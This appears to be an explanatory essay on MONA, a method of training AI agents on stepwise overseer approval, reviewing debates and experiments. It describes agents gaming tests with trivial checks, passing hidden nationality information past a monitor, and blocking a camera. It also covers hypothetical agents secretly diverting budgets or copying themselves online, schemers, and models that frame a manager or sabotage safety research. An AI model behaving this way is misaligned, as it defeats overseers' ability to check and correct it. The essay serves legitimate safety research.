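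If the overseer can't predict the later paragraphs in enough detail to reproduce the propaganda, she also can't reward other plans that depend on that much detail. If she can, the agent can manipulate her through her predictions. Ngo thought that useful work generally needs more precision than persuasion does. To train an agent to build a rocket in a simulation, the overseer would have to approve particular nuts and bolts months before the rocket needs them. He thought it possible but unlikely that she could predict well enough to train the rocket builder but not well enough to reproduce the propaganda.

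The dilemma depends on foresight being a single quantity, which is doubtful. An engineer can check whether a bolt will hold by looking up its strength, without imagining anything the agent might later write to her. The novel is also a weak example for an overseer without tools, because she has to imagine the propaganda herself, and it can be only as persuasive as she can make it. The danger is much greater if software writes the coming paragraphs for her. Ngo suggested that she might run another copy of the simulation to see what a step would lead to, though he admitted that this hardly counts as myopic.

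*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives a small example of an agent held back by its overseer's limited foresight. The agent has to push a block into a hole in a simple grid game, and it can cheat by blocking a camera. When a trained model provided the approval, the agent in the best run never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent when the approval was perfect. These were pilot runs on a reduced budget, and the agent had no way to persuade anyone, so they bear only on the half of the dilemma about limited foresight.

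Turner's objection was that many separate judgments would have to add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the judgments aren't really separate. The overseer judges every paragraph by whether it will lead to a bestseller, so one mistaken idea of how the book ends can raise her ratings for all of them. This removes much of the protection Turner expected from many judgments. But Turner also pointed out that manipulating an overseer isn't the same as seeking power. The agent might get its best ratings by misleading her about the current step and leaving the rest of the world alone. Ngo replied, as he had about the berries, that an overseer who rates steps by how much they help will approve some that give the agent more power. That seems right for a larger budget or wider access to company files. It is less convincing for a step she would recognize as an attempt to escape her control, so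 Turner's argument is a better reason to doubt an open takeover than to doubt manipulation.

### Imitation, and thinking the overseer would approve of

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued that an agent trained to imitate its overseer avoids the problem in the example of the novel. Training scores the agent's paragraph by how similar it is to the one the overseer would have written. She may think hard about where her own paragraph leads, but nobody evaluates where the agent's paragraph leads, so the agent gets no reward for planning propaganda.

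Ngo called this a reasonable point but didn't expect imitation to compete with other ways of training agents. Hubinger's reply works, although it gives up the credit that approval was meant to give for good steps the overseer could recognize but wouldn't have thought of. Hubinger hoped to make up for this by having the agent imitate a much more capable overseer, a person who can consult simulated copies of herself, which can in turn consult further copies. It also matters who the agent imitates. Abram Demski, a researcher who joined the discussion, noted that copying each step of an agent trained on outcomes is no different from training on outcomes.

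Christiano's answer, from his 2014 essay, is that Arthur could use Hugh's approval to choose his calculations as well as his actions. If Arthur only looks for the action with the highest rating, he may find one that Hugh overrates because Hugh doesn't understand it. But finding it takes a series of calculations, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes, so Arthur wouldn't begin one.

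One reader objected that this only moves the errors down a level, because Hugh can misjudge a line of thought just as he can misjudge an action. A bigger problem for current systems is that nobody can directly specify how a trained agent thinks. In 2014 Christiano believed that a search which judged candidate agents only by their behavior probably couldn't produce an approval-directed one. He later came to think it probably could, and made it a priority to show how or to understand the obstacles. An approval-directed agent, if someone builds one, may well avoid exploiting rating errors. But MONA rates steps, which doesn't ensure that the overseer would endorse the thinking behind them.

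### Would training find the manipulation?

When Filan raised the novel example in 2025, Lindner agreed that a manipulative novelist could be an optimal agent under myopic training. But he thought training was much less likely to produce one, because it changes an agent gradually, by reinforcing behavior rated slightly better than the alternatives. In Lindner's view, Ngo's argument starts with an agent that already plans far ahead and tries to deceive its overseer.

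Filan responded with a story in which gradual changes are enough. An agent that makes chemicals for an overseer happens to produce a slightly toxic one that makes people feel woozy and content. The overseer imagines trying it, realizes that she would then approve of it, and so approves of it now. The agent then gets a little more approval for each slightly more toxic version. Filan called the story unrealistic, but Lindner had no argument against it. He said that the outcome reward was "leaking into the approval feedback", because the overseer was approving of a future that she wouldn't endorse if she thought it over.

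They then discussed how much foresight is dangerous. With the friendly testing lab, an engineer who suspects nothing has no reason to approve favors for it, and one who foresees the whole scheme will disapprove of them. The danger comes when she foresees only part of it, for instance if she learns from forecasting software that projects on good terms with this lab nearly always pass, but doesn't learn why. Lindner expected overseers to be in this position less often than at either extreme, but he agreed that a prediction market could put them there.

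Filan imagined an agent that proposes to set up a company or write a program to pursue some goal. Even without forecasting tools, the overseer may correctly expect the company to reach the goal but have no idea what it will do along the way. She could refuse all such proposals, but they are hard to identify, because even talking to a friend can lead someone else to work on a goal. Lindner called this the key problem in designing approval and said that he and his colleagues had no general solution.

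His answer to the novel example is therefore strongest when the overseer relies on her own understanding. It gets weaker as she adopts forecasting tools, which she might need in order to train a more capable agent. This is a milder form of Ngo's dilemma, and Lindner's reply doesn't resolve it.

### An overseer stronger than the agent

Shah hoped to avoid the dilemma by using amplification to keep the overseer more capable than the agent. In a related method called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and Shah suggested thinking of the judge and one debater together as the overseer of the other. The agent would still be useful because it could do the same work much faster than such an overseer. It could even use strategies nobody had thought of, as long as the overseer could have come up with them.

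Shah accepted that, for an agent more powerful than its overseer, this reply depends on the agent correctly applying what it has learned to situations she can't judge. He saw little reason to expect myopic training to be much better at ensuring this than ordinary training, if it was better at all.

Ngo said he, too, had mainly been considering overseers more intelligent than their agents. If such an overseer judges each step by predicting its outcome and rating how good that outcome looks, her rating can still be wrong. Shah thought a more intelligent overseer could also judge steps in other ways, as people do when they follow habits and rules of thumb. He and Ngo agreed that this was their main disagreement, and Ngo added that the answer would depend on what happens during amplification.

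In the meantime, Ngo preferred to add some myopic supervision to training that still relied mostly on outcomes. The simplest version fails in the programming example, where the agent learns to write easy tests even though ordinary training already counts the reviewer's rating.

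## Does judging steps in advance stop hidden long-range plans?

Farquhar and colleagues tested the programming example and two other tasks in which an early step can prepare a later hack. In each task, they trained some agents in the ordinary way and others with MONA. In the two tasks that used language models, they scored both groups in exactly the same way. The groups differed only in whether a later step's score could reinforce the earlier step. So if the MONA agents hacked less, it wasn't because someone had noticed the hack and penalized it.

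### Tests that the agent writes for itself

The agent in the programming task was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model that Google released in 2024. It received a beginner's problem in Python, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program. A separate copy of Flash, which stayed the same throughout, rated the tests between 0 and 1 for whether they were valid and correct. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for long code. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. They checked whether the programs really worked by running them on good tests that the agents never saw. They trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds.

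For the first few hundred training steps, both kinds of agent mostly got better at programming. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agents often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, one agent repeated a test with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. Later in training, the ordinary agents' programs usually just returned a fixed value, which passed the agents' own tests but did badly on the hidden ones. The MONA agents got lower training scores but wrote programs that did better on the hidden tests. They had also tried this hack during training, but the training didn't reinforce it.

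A very small advantage can be enough to teach an agent this hack. Leaving out the sorting shortens the program by eight characters, which gains the agent 0.016 points because the penalty for long code is 0.002 per character. The rating of the tests counts for only a tenth as much as the program's score, so in ordinary training the grader would have to rate thorough tests 0.16 higher than trivial ones to cancel that gain. Under MONA, the gain affects only the program-writing step, so even a small difference in the ratings can determine which tests the agent learns to write. Giving the ratings more weight might also have made ordinary training safer in this task.

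All of this assumes that the grader rates thorough tests higher than trivial ones. Filan pointed out that if the grader rated only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as any others. Lindner replied that the grader probably also rated fuller tests slightly higher, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA agents avoided trivial ones. He and his colleagues had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

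The grader's instructions give some support to Filan's concern. Each test with a valid input and the right expected answer earns a full point, and the score is the average across tests. There is no rule about repetition or coverage, so a grader that followed the instructions strictly would give ten copies of a correct but trivial test a perfect score. It might also favor trivial tests, because they are easier to get right. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of words, a MONA agent tested whole sentences and got some of the expected answers wrong, so a strict grader would have scored it lower than if it had written only easy tests and got them right.

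Lindner's defense is that a human reviewer would also find trivial tests odd. This is fair, and ordinary training with the same grader did lead to hacking. But the MONA agents' overseer probably already preferred good work a little, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents would have learned if the first half of the hack had looked as good as honest work.

### Loan decisions without nationality

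In the second task, Flash reviewed loan applications from invented people. The researchers marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed the answer for a random 30 percent of applications, and made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

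The agent had to rewrite each application without the nationality, and a monitor penalized any reference to it. The agent then decided from the rewritten text alone, earning 1 point for a right answer and losing 1 for a wrong one. An agent that ignores nationality can be right at most 70% of the time, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so a higher average suggests that the rewritten text still conveyed the nationality.

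Across five runs of each method, the MONA agents averaged about 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored higher, although the monitor penalized almost nothing in either group. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the same answer as correct. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed. The ordinary agents had therefore learned to pass along the nationality without the monitor detecting it, and to use it.

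This is good evidence that a hidden two-step strategy can disappear when the second step no longer reinforces the first, but weaker evidence that approval can guide an agent. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They think Flash tended to avoid the subject even before they trained it. The monitor's score was the only approval in the task, so approval seems to have contributed little.

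Also, nobody rated whether the rewritten application kept the facts needed for a good decision. Lindner told Filan the team was surprised that MONA worked without such a rating. He thinks it did because the applications were short and the agent could repeat nearly everything in them. In a longer task, the overseer would have to judge which details will matter later, which is the kind of foresight the proposal requires of her.

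Filan also wondered whether a rewritten application might carry faint traces of the applicant's nationality by accident. Training on the decision would then teach the agent to read them. Lindner thought this might still happen with stronger training. MONA removes the reward for leaving such traces, but the agent can still be rewarded for reading them.

### The camera and the two boxes

To study longer tasks, the researchers used a game on a four-by-four grid, based on a 2015 blog post by AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, and a game lasts at most 50 moves. The second box is therefore always worth the extra moves, and the agent can get it by first pushing a box into the camera's line of sight to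 block its view of the hole.

To set the approval ratings, the researchers computed how a well-behaved player would play the game. They rated each of the agent's moves by how many points that player could expect to collect after it. Blocking the camera gets no special credit because the well-behaved player wouldn't go on to push in a second box.

They trained small neural networks on this game, ten times with each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives the final rates from the data they released. The ordinary agents hacked in 91.5 percent of games and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agents never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of games.

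MONA agents might avoid the hack only because they never come across it. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always hacked. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behavior about as quickly as an agent that started from scratch, with similar results across all three runs. This is the most direct evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, as well as what the agent tries.

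But in this game the overseer already knew how to play perfectly. The agent could have learned the same behavior by copying the well-behaved player, and in a real project nobody can supply perfect ratings. So the researchers repeated the experiment with errors in the overseer's ratings, and varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to consider.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A designer doesn't have to choose between training on one step and training on the whole task. Rewards can count for a fixed number of steps, M, with the overseer's approval covering everything after that:

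r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹rᴍ + A

A is the overseer's forecast of the agent's prospects after those M steps. When M is 1, the method is MONA. When M covers the whole task, the overseer has nothing left to forecast and the method becomes ordinary training. The method counts rewards within M steps and ignores later ones, whereas a discount factor makes later rewards count gradually less.

In the camera game with accurate approval, the agent behaved well when M was 1. It began to hack once M was large enough for it to connect blocking the camera with the extra points. This happened at smaller values of M when the agent started from positions where the hack took fewer moves.

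When the researchers added random errors to the approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed to finish the task. It needed to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes, but if it looked too far, it found the hack. Lindner told Filan that the safe range was fairly wide, about 5 to 15 moves. A less accurate overseer raises the lower end and leaves the upper end about where it was, so the range shrinks.

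How far ahead the agent can safely look depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a version of the game where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without hacking. Someone running a real project wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, and would have to guess low. A low guess works only if the overseer has enough foresight to cover the rest of the task.

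The errors did less harm than Lindner expected. He also called random noise a "pretty benign noise model", because random errors are unlikely to favor the particular moves that prepare a hack. An overseer who makes the same mistake every time could do more damage, but the experiment didn't include one. Large random errors still did some harm, since the agent avoided the hack better with no approval than with very noisy approval. Without approval, however, it had to look further ahead before it could do the task at all.

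Looking further ahead doesn't always bring a higher score, either. Lindner described an example in which an agent chooses between two paths, with rewards roughly like these:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, because 1 is more than −1. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path. The agent that looks one step ahead gets the highest total by luck.

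The agent could stumble into a hack in the same way. If the 100 points on the upper path came from a friendly testing lab, myopic training would lead the agent there because the first step happened to look good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that MONA prevents multi-step hacks, even with perfect training. They consider stumbling into hacks much less dangerous than actively searching for them, and very unlikely in practice. That seems plausible for a hack with many unusual steps, but less so for one that begins with an ordinary business decision.

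### Where the hacking came back

The most important result comes from the version of the loan task in which a frozen model, which the researchers no longer trained, made the loan decision. That model's score served as the approval for the agent's rewriting. Although the agent's training was still myopic, the agent quickly learned to pass on the nationality, and changing the nationality again changed the loan decisions.

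If the rewritten application reveals nothing about nationality, the frozen model can average at most 0.4 points. If the agent's rewriting leads the model to accept the Welsh applicants and reject the English ones, the average can approach 1. The agent receives that whole gain as approval for the rewriting, so ignoring later rewards doesn't remove the incentive for the hack.

A frozen model may not be a safe judge, because the agent can learn how it tends to decide even though the model can't learn to cooperate with the agent. Something similar happened early in ordinary training. When the researchers gave the ordinary agents' rewritten applications to a frozen model, it did nearly as well as the agents themselves, because the agents were mostly exploiting decision habits that Flash already had. Later in training, the agents did better than the frozen model, which suggests that their rewriting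 and decision steps had adapted to each other.

The approval in the camera game also came from working out how a fixed player would finish. This caused no trouble because the well-behaved player would never push in a second box, whatever the agent did beforehand. In the loan task, however, the agent could influence how the frozen model finished. A human overseer who finishes a task to see how it goes is somewhere between these two cases, because she would refuse to complete a hack she recognized but might unknowingly complete others.

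Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval by how safe they expect each to be. The table shows, safest first, how each would apply to the lidar project. In that project, supplier A has a good record only because a friendly lab passes its faulty sensors.

| How the engineer rates the choice of supplier A | What she gives up | Can the friendly lab raise A's rating? |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the project with A | Steps that only a more capable agent could use | Not if she knows nothing about the lab |
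| She predicts how useful A will be if the agent carries on | Steps whose value she can't see | Not if she knows nothing about the lab |
| She asks a prediction market or a research team | Knowing why A gets a good forecast | Yes, if a forecaster knows about the lab and doesn't tell her |
| She finishes the project herself and uses her own result | Protection against hacks she completes without noticing | Yes, if she happens to use the lab |
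| She has the agent finish the project in a simulator | Protection against any hack that works in the simulator | Yes, if the simulated lab is also lenient |
| She has the agent finish the real project and uses its reward | All the protection that MONA offers | Yes |

The researchers say that in their main experiments, the overseer based approval on a prediction of how useful a step would be if the agent continued the task. In the loan task, the frozen model stood in for an overseer who finishes the job herself. The researchers left it to others to compare the six methods in a realistic setting.

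Approval can still be unsafe when it is given before anyone knows the outcome. A prediction market, for example, gives its forecast in advance and can still reward supplier A for the lab's leniency.

### An overseer who learns from past results

Most people judge a plan partly by how similar plans have turned out. An engineer who doesn't know how the current project will end may still remember that projects with supplier A usually succeed. If she uses that memory to judge the agent's steps, outcomes could again influence the agent's training.

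In an online exchange with a reader about this problem, Christiano considered an action that works well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who approves only what she can explain can't approve it. If she approves it because similar actions have worked before, the agent may know something she doesn't about why those actions only appeared to work. Christiano concluded that the dangers of rewarding results can appear even when the overseer never sees the results of the action she is rating. He also thought that an agent would be less competitive if its overseer never reasoned from past experience.

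Earlier in the exchange, Christiano said that when people make sophisticated decisions themselves, they understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. The reader objected that people who rely on past results don't always have this understanding. For example, someone with an imperfect detector for network attacks might try several defenses and keep one that only stops the detector from working. Training is a much more powerful search than a person trying defenses. It can try far more actions, so it is more likely to find one that fools the detector.

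Suppose the engineer's records for the lidar project show that 60 percent of projects with supplier A succeeded and 40 percent with supplier B. She rates the two choices 0.6 and 0.4 without looking at how the current project turns out. The agent learns to choose A, just as it would have from outcome rewards, so the lab's leniency still influences the training through her records.

This route is narrower than ordinary training as long as the records are coarse. They may show which suppliers did well, but they don't cover the thousands of small choices through which an agent could learn to win over a lab. Records from before the agent existed also can't include anything it did to improve its own rating. Both limits weaken if the company logs the agent's projects in detail and its engineers use those logs to rate later projects. The results of each batch then shape the approval for the next,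 so the company is slowly doing outcome training by hand. To avoid this, the engineer would have to find out why A's projects succeeded before letting their success affect her rating.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, describes an automated overseer that learns from past games of Camera Dropbox. Heath trained two simple statistical models on moves sampled from these games. One estimates the chance that a move belongs to a game with the intended ending, and the other the chance that it belongs to a game with a hack. The overseer's approval is the first estimate minus the second, so a move with a 30 percent chance of the intended ending and a 50 percent chance of a hack would get −0.2.

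This overseer's training data distinguish hacked games from honest ones, an advantage that a real overseer may lack. In the lidar project, for example, a pass from the friendly lab would appear in the records as a success. Much of MONA's appeal is that the overseer doesn't have to recognize a hack, but automating the overseer this way requires someone to have recognized it already.

| Training in the camera game | Intended behavior | Hacking | Neither |
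|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, full length | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, best short run | 11.9% | 0% | 88.1% |

Heath's best run with learned approval lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to hack, and that the approval may have been too weak to teach it any coherent behavior. With longer training, it might have learned the task or found the hack. An ordinary agent might not have learned to block the camera in 1,536 steps either, so the 0 percent hacking rate is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

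### From two steps to long projects

None of these experiments tested a language model on a long task. The language models' tasks had two steps, and the agents that took up to 50 steps were small programs playing a game whose best moves the researchers could calculate.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more complicated task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a price limit for each auction and earned the difference when it won for less. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this, sometimes by openly telling each other their limits, but they went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspect their training setup was at fault. Because the ordinarily trained agents didn't keep colluding, the task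 couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

The researchers had a similar problem with early versions of the programming task, in which Flash rarely tried to hack and both methods produced safe agents. The final version begins by telling Flash that it is a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because Flash was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve. The researchers believe this instruction subtly affected what the model tried and learned. The experiments are therefore evidence of what MONA does when a hack is easy to reach, but they don't measure how often ordinary training would lead to hacking in a normal product.

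Flash is also an old model by now. MONA gives no credit for later rewards however capable the agent is, so there is no obvious reason for this protection to fail with a stronger model. But a stronger model could fit more of a hack into a single step, which MONA doesn't defend against. It could also make the first step of a longer hack look better than honest work, and the programming experiment, with its helpful grader, didn't test that.

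Lindner told Filan that he and his colleagues had hoped to produce much more realistic demonstrations. When they started, language-model agents on long tasks rarely tried anything sensible, so training had little good behavior to reinforce. By 2025 he expected this to be much easier. He wanted researchers to choose a task for which they really wanted the best possible agent and compare kinds of approval on it. He also suggested testing models that write out long reasoning before they answer, since developers often reward only the final answer.

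As Lindner noted, developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually score one response at a time, which is close to MONA. But a chatbot's answer is usually finished when the person rates it. An engineer who rates a lidar agent's choice of supplier has to predict the choice's effects over months of further work, and these experiments never asked a human overseer to do anything like that.

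## Can an agent trained one step at a time still have long-range aims?

An agent trained to earn high ratings from a far-sighted overseer has to think about the future. If the engineer marks down suppliers who deliver late, the agent does better when it can predict which ones will. Both sides therefore agree that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this, since they want agents whose early steps prepare for later ones.

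The dispute is about what the agent will come to want. It might forecast next year's sensor market only because the forecast helps it predict today's rating, much as a meteorologist can predict a storm without wanting one. Or it might come to care about the sensor itself, and act on that even when a different action would get a higher rating.

### How a long-range aim could form inside one step

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes describes an AI that may spend hours thinking privately before it produces a single email. Training scores only the email, but it reinforces whatever thinking led to a better one. That includes breaking a problem into subgoals, inventing strategies no person would use, noticing gaps in the AI's own knowledge, and working out how the engineer would react to different drafts. Byrnes considers this last skill fairly harmless in itself but worries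 that it could carry over to other kinds of manipulation.

An agent with these skills could pursue a long plan if it had a long-range goal, and Byrnes thinks it probably would have one. The engineer's beliefs about the future are related to what actually happens, so the agent's own expectations help it predict her ratings. She will usually give high ratings to steps that the agent expects to help the sensor. An agent that wants a better sensor and an agent that wants high ratings will therefore both do well in training. If training produces the first kind when the designer wanted the second, the result is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns an aim that fits the training scores but differs from the intended aim in new situations.

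A long-range aim could go unnoticed. Suppose, for example, that the agent chooses each step by adding the rating it expects from the engineer to one-fifth of the good it expects that step to do for the sensor.

| Situation | Possible step | Expected rating | Expected good for the sensor | Rating plus one-fifth of the good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Ask two suppliers for quotes | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
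| In training | Commit to one supplier now | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| After training | Report that the budget has run out | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| After training | Secretly move money to keep the project going | 0.10 | 5.0 | 1.10 |

In training, the agent asks for quotes, which is also the step with the highest rating, so training has nothing to correct. When the budget runs out, the agent moves the money, even though it knows the engineer would object. She can give that step a very low rating afterward, and the next update might fix the agent. Byrnes worries about steps that nobody can undo, such as an agent copying itself onto the internet. A capable agent might succeed on its first attempt, before training could correct it.

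Yudkowsky raised the related objection that a system trained to predict people might learn that they approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, get that quantity slightly wrong and do something irreversible, such as killing its users. Christiano, who thought that a rough idea of what people want would be enough to keep an agent safe, replied on Arbital that this would be an obviously bad prediction of a human, and that the question is how hard it would be for the agent to notice this. His reply is convincing for an agent that aims only to predict approval correctly. It doesn't help with the agent in the table, which correctly predicts the rating of 0.10 and moves the money anyway.

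Byrnes warns that his argument assumes future AI will learn mostly by reinforcement, somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime, and will tend to keep the first aim that explains its rewards. He is less worried about a system that learns almost everything by imitating human writing, because he expects its plans to resemble ordinary human plans. Current language-model agents learn in both ways, so his argument applies to them only in part, and it applies more as developers use more reinforcement learning.

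### Why training may discourage such aims

Myopic training would have weakened a stronger attachment to the sensor. If the agent had added more than a quarter of the expected good, it would have committed to one supplier immediately, and that step has a lower rating. Ordinary training could strengthen the attachment, because the good done for the sensor would eventually raise the agent's score.

Karnofsky gives the main reply to Byrnes, in a comment that Byrnes quotes. He grants that goal misgeneralization could still cause trouble but calls it "noticeably less likely" than the trouble that comes from rewarding unintended outcomes. He also suggests that misleading stand-ins for the intended goal might matter less when people rate the process. Byrnes allows that this is possible but says it would only mean that training on outcomes is even worse. But a developer who has to choose between the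 two would then have a good reason to choose myopic training.

The reply has limits because training corrects an aim only when the aim changes what the agent does. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent might think about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to them. Training gives it no incentive to do so, but the kind of agent that does well in other respects might also find this a good idea. One reader compared the agent's steps to generations in an economic model, where each generation looks after itself and may want to restrict what the next can do. Shah agreed that such conflicts could arise if the overseer was bad enough.

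Developers could also try to provoke the dangerous choice during training, by staging a budget crisis and penalizing the agent if it moves the money. Byrnes mentions such traps as a plausible direction, but points out that if they worked, the agent would be safe because of the traps rather than the step-by-step ratings. The agent might also learn only to avoid getting caught.

### Which motives training selects for

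More recent work tries to predict motives from what training reinforces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats a trained AI as a collection of patterns that compete for influence over its actions. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behavior that training reinforces. Three kinds of motive do very well by this standard:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as continued use by the developer.
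- A *schemer* wants something further off, such as long-term power, and behaves well in training so that the developer will put it to use.
- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and flattering the user in another, that together earn high scores.

A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that the best-performing versions of all three would behave the same in training. They could act very differently once the developer gives them real work.

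In the original post's model, rating steps instead of outcomes weakens the selection of motives to achieve particular outcomes, but it doesn't change how strongly training selects schemers. A schemer will do whatever gets it deployed, and it can produce well-rated steps as readily as good results. This doesn't contradict Karnofsky, because how well a schemer would do in training is separate from how likely one is to appear. The post notes that many possible long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely to appear. But it also notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about why it should behave well for now, and training may favor agents that skip this reasoning.

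The post also describes a case close to Byrnes's. A company that wants to speed up AI research over several years can't wait for the final results before rating an agent's work, so it rates each step by how much it seems to help. The agent could come to want faster AI progress for the company, because the company designed its ratings to track that progress.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) is more favorable to MONA. It distinguishes an agent that wants a high reward for the whole task from one that wants a high score only for its current action. The two behave identically in ordinary language-model training, which gives a single reward at the end. MONA scores each action separately, so developers could use it to produce the second kind deliberately. Such an agent would find it nearly impossible to seize power with one action, and it would have less reason to coordinate its actions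 with each other. The post presents this obstacle to coordination as only limited reassurance, because it describes the arguments for expecting it as fragile.

Redwood Research also suggests that a developer could remove the approval once training has produced this kind of agent. Every action would then share the final reward, and the agent would be as useful as an ordinary one. But the overseer would no longer control the plan, and safety would depend on the agent having acquired the motive the developer hoped for.

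Evidence about current models is mildly encouraging. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes their misalignment as somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, which it considers safer in many ways than scheming. But motives may change after training. The May 2026 follow-up acknowledges that the selection model omits the effects of an agent's own reflection, which could be the main influence on its motives. It also predicts that motives will change during use as agents gain better memory and communicate more with each other. A lidar agent that reads its own notes for months could pick up an aim from them that no rating had influenced.

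### How much an agent should do in one step

Both kinds of risk grow with the size of a step. A longer step gives the agent more time to think, lets it do more before anyone rates it, and can contain a complete hack. In the programming experiment, MONA prevented a two-step hack of writing easy tests and then a trivial program. If both had counted as one step with one combined score, MONA could have reinforced the same behavior.

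Farquhar and colleagues want each step to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, as well as too small to cause a catastrophe. These two limits can differ a lot. A day of programming in a sealed workspace may do little harm but be too much for the engineer to check, while an email that she can read in ten seconds may commit the carmaker to a ruinous contract. A weak agent might be allowed long steps, but the researchers warn that the limit could be severe for an agent far more capable than people, and that its size is uncertain.

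Steps can also be too small. In the discussion under the blog post, Shah said that if each action were a single click, he would consider letting the agent take perhaps 100 per step. A task of 2,000 clicks would then take 20 steps instead of 2,000, and the overseer would judge a piece of work with a recognizable purpose, which a single click may not have.

Agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. During such a task, an agent may run programs, read error messages and change its approach hundreds of times. In MONA, a step ends whenever the agent gets a response it could react to, so one task can contain hundreds of steps. The designer can either provide a rating for each step or group the steps, most simply by giving one rating for the finished work.

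That rating would reinforce everything the agent did that day, including early actions that helped only because of what happened later. For anything it did in the outside world, this amounts to training on outcomes. The designer could avoid that by having the agent spend the day in a sealed workspace, where it couldn't email a supplier or spend money. But the agent could still write easy tests for its own program. An agent can therefore work all day without interruption after training, as long as the designer trained it on much smaller steps.

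### Does cheating within one step stay small?

MONA's designers tolerate single-step hacks because they expect these hacks to be useless more often than dangerous. Several research teams have since studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They didn't use MONA, but many of the cheats they studied could easily be done in one step.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on sample conversations in which an assistant games its grading. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you note whose score depends on how often it uses phrases like "grateful". A model can cheat on this task in a single reply. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), the trained models also cheated on unfamiliar and more realistic tasks, and in more blatant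 ways. Some also became misaligned in other ways. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating learned in a very simple setting also carried over to unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

More worryingly, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because the training never directly rewarded any of these behaviors. The team had told the models about ways to cheat, either in the instructions or through invented documents, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. One cheat was a line of code that ends the program before any test can run and reports success.

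Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four publicly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway. When the models had only read about the cheats in about 70,000 invented documents, two of the four learned to cheat. In those runs, the rate of misaligned behavior averaged between 5.7 and 12.8 percent across six tests.

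Most of that came from a test in which the model works as a trading assistant. It learns that the firm will expand its AI trading program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has a chance to frame one. It did so 65 percent of the time in the worst run and 15 percent in the mildest. The test is directly relevant to long-range aims because framing the manager brings a benefit only after the current task, and nothing like it had earned a reward in training. The smaller of the two models produced the worst run, but the comparison is less clear for that model because it also drifted toward misalignment when the researchers trained it the same way with the cheats disabled.

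Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. They largely prevented the rise with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its other behavior stayed about as good as in runs without cheating. Models taught the same message beforehand through documents had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55) than models that learned to cheat without any such message (0.25 to 0.36).

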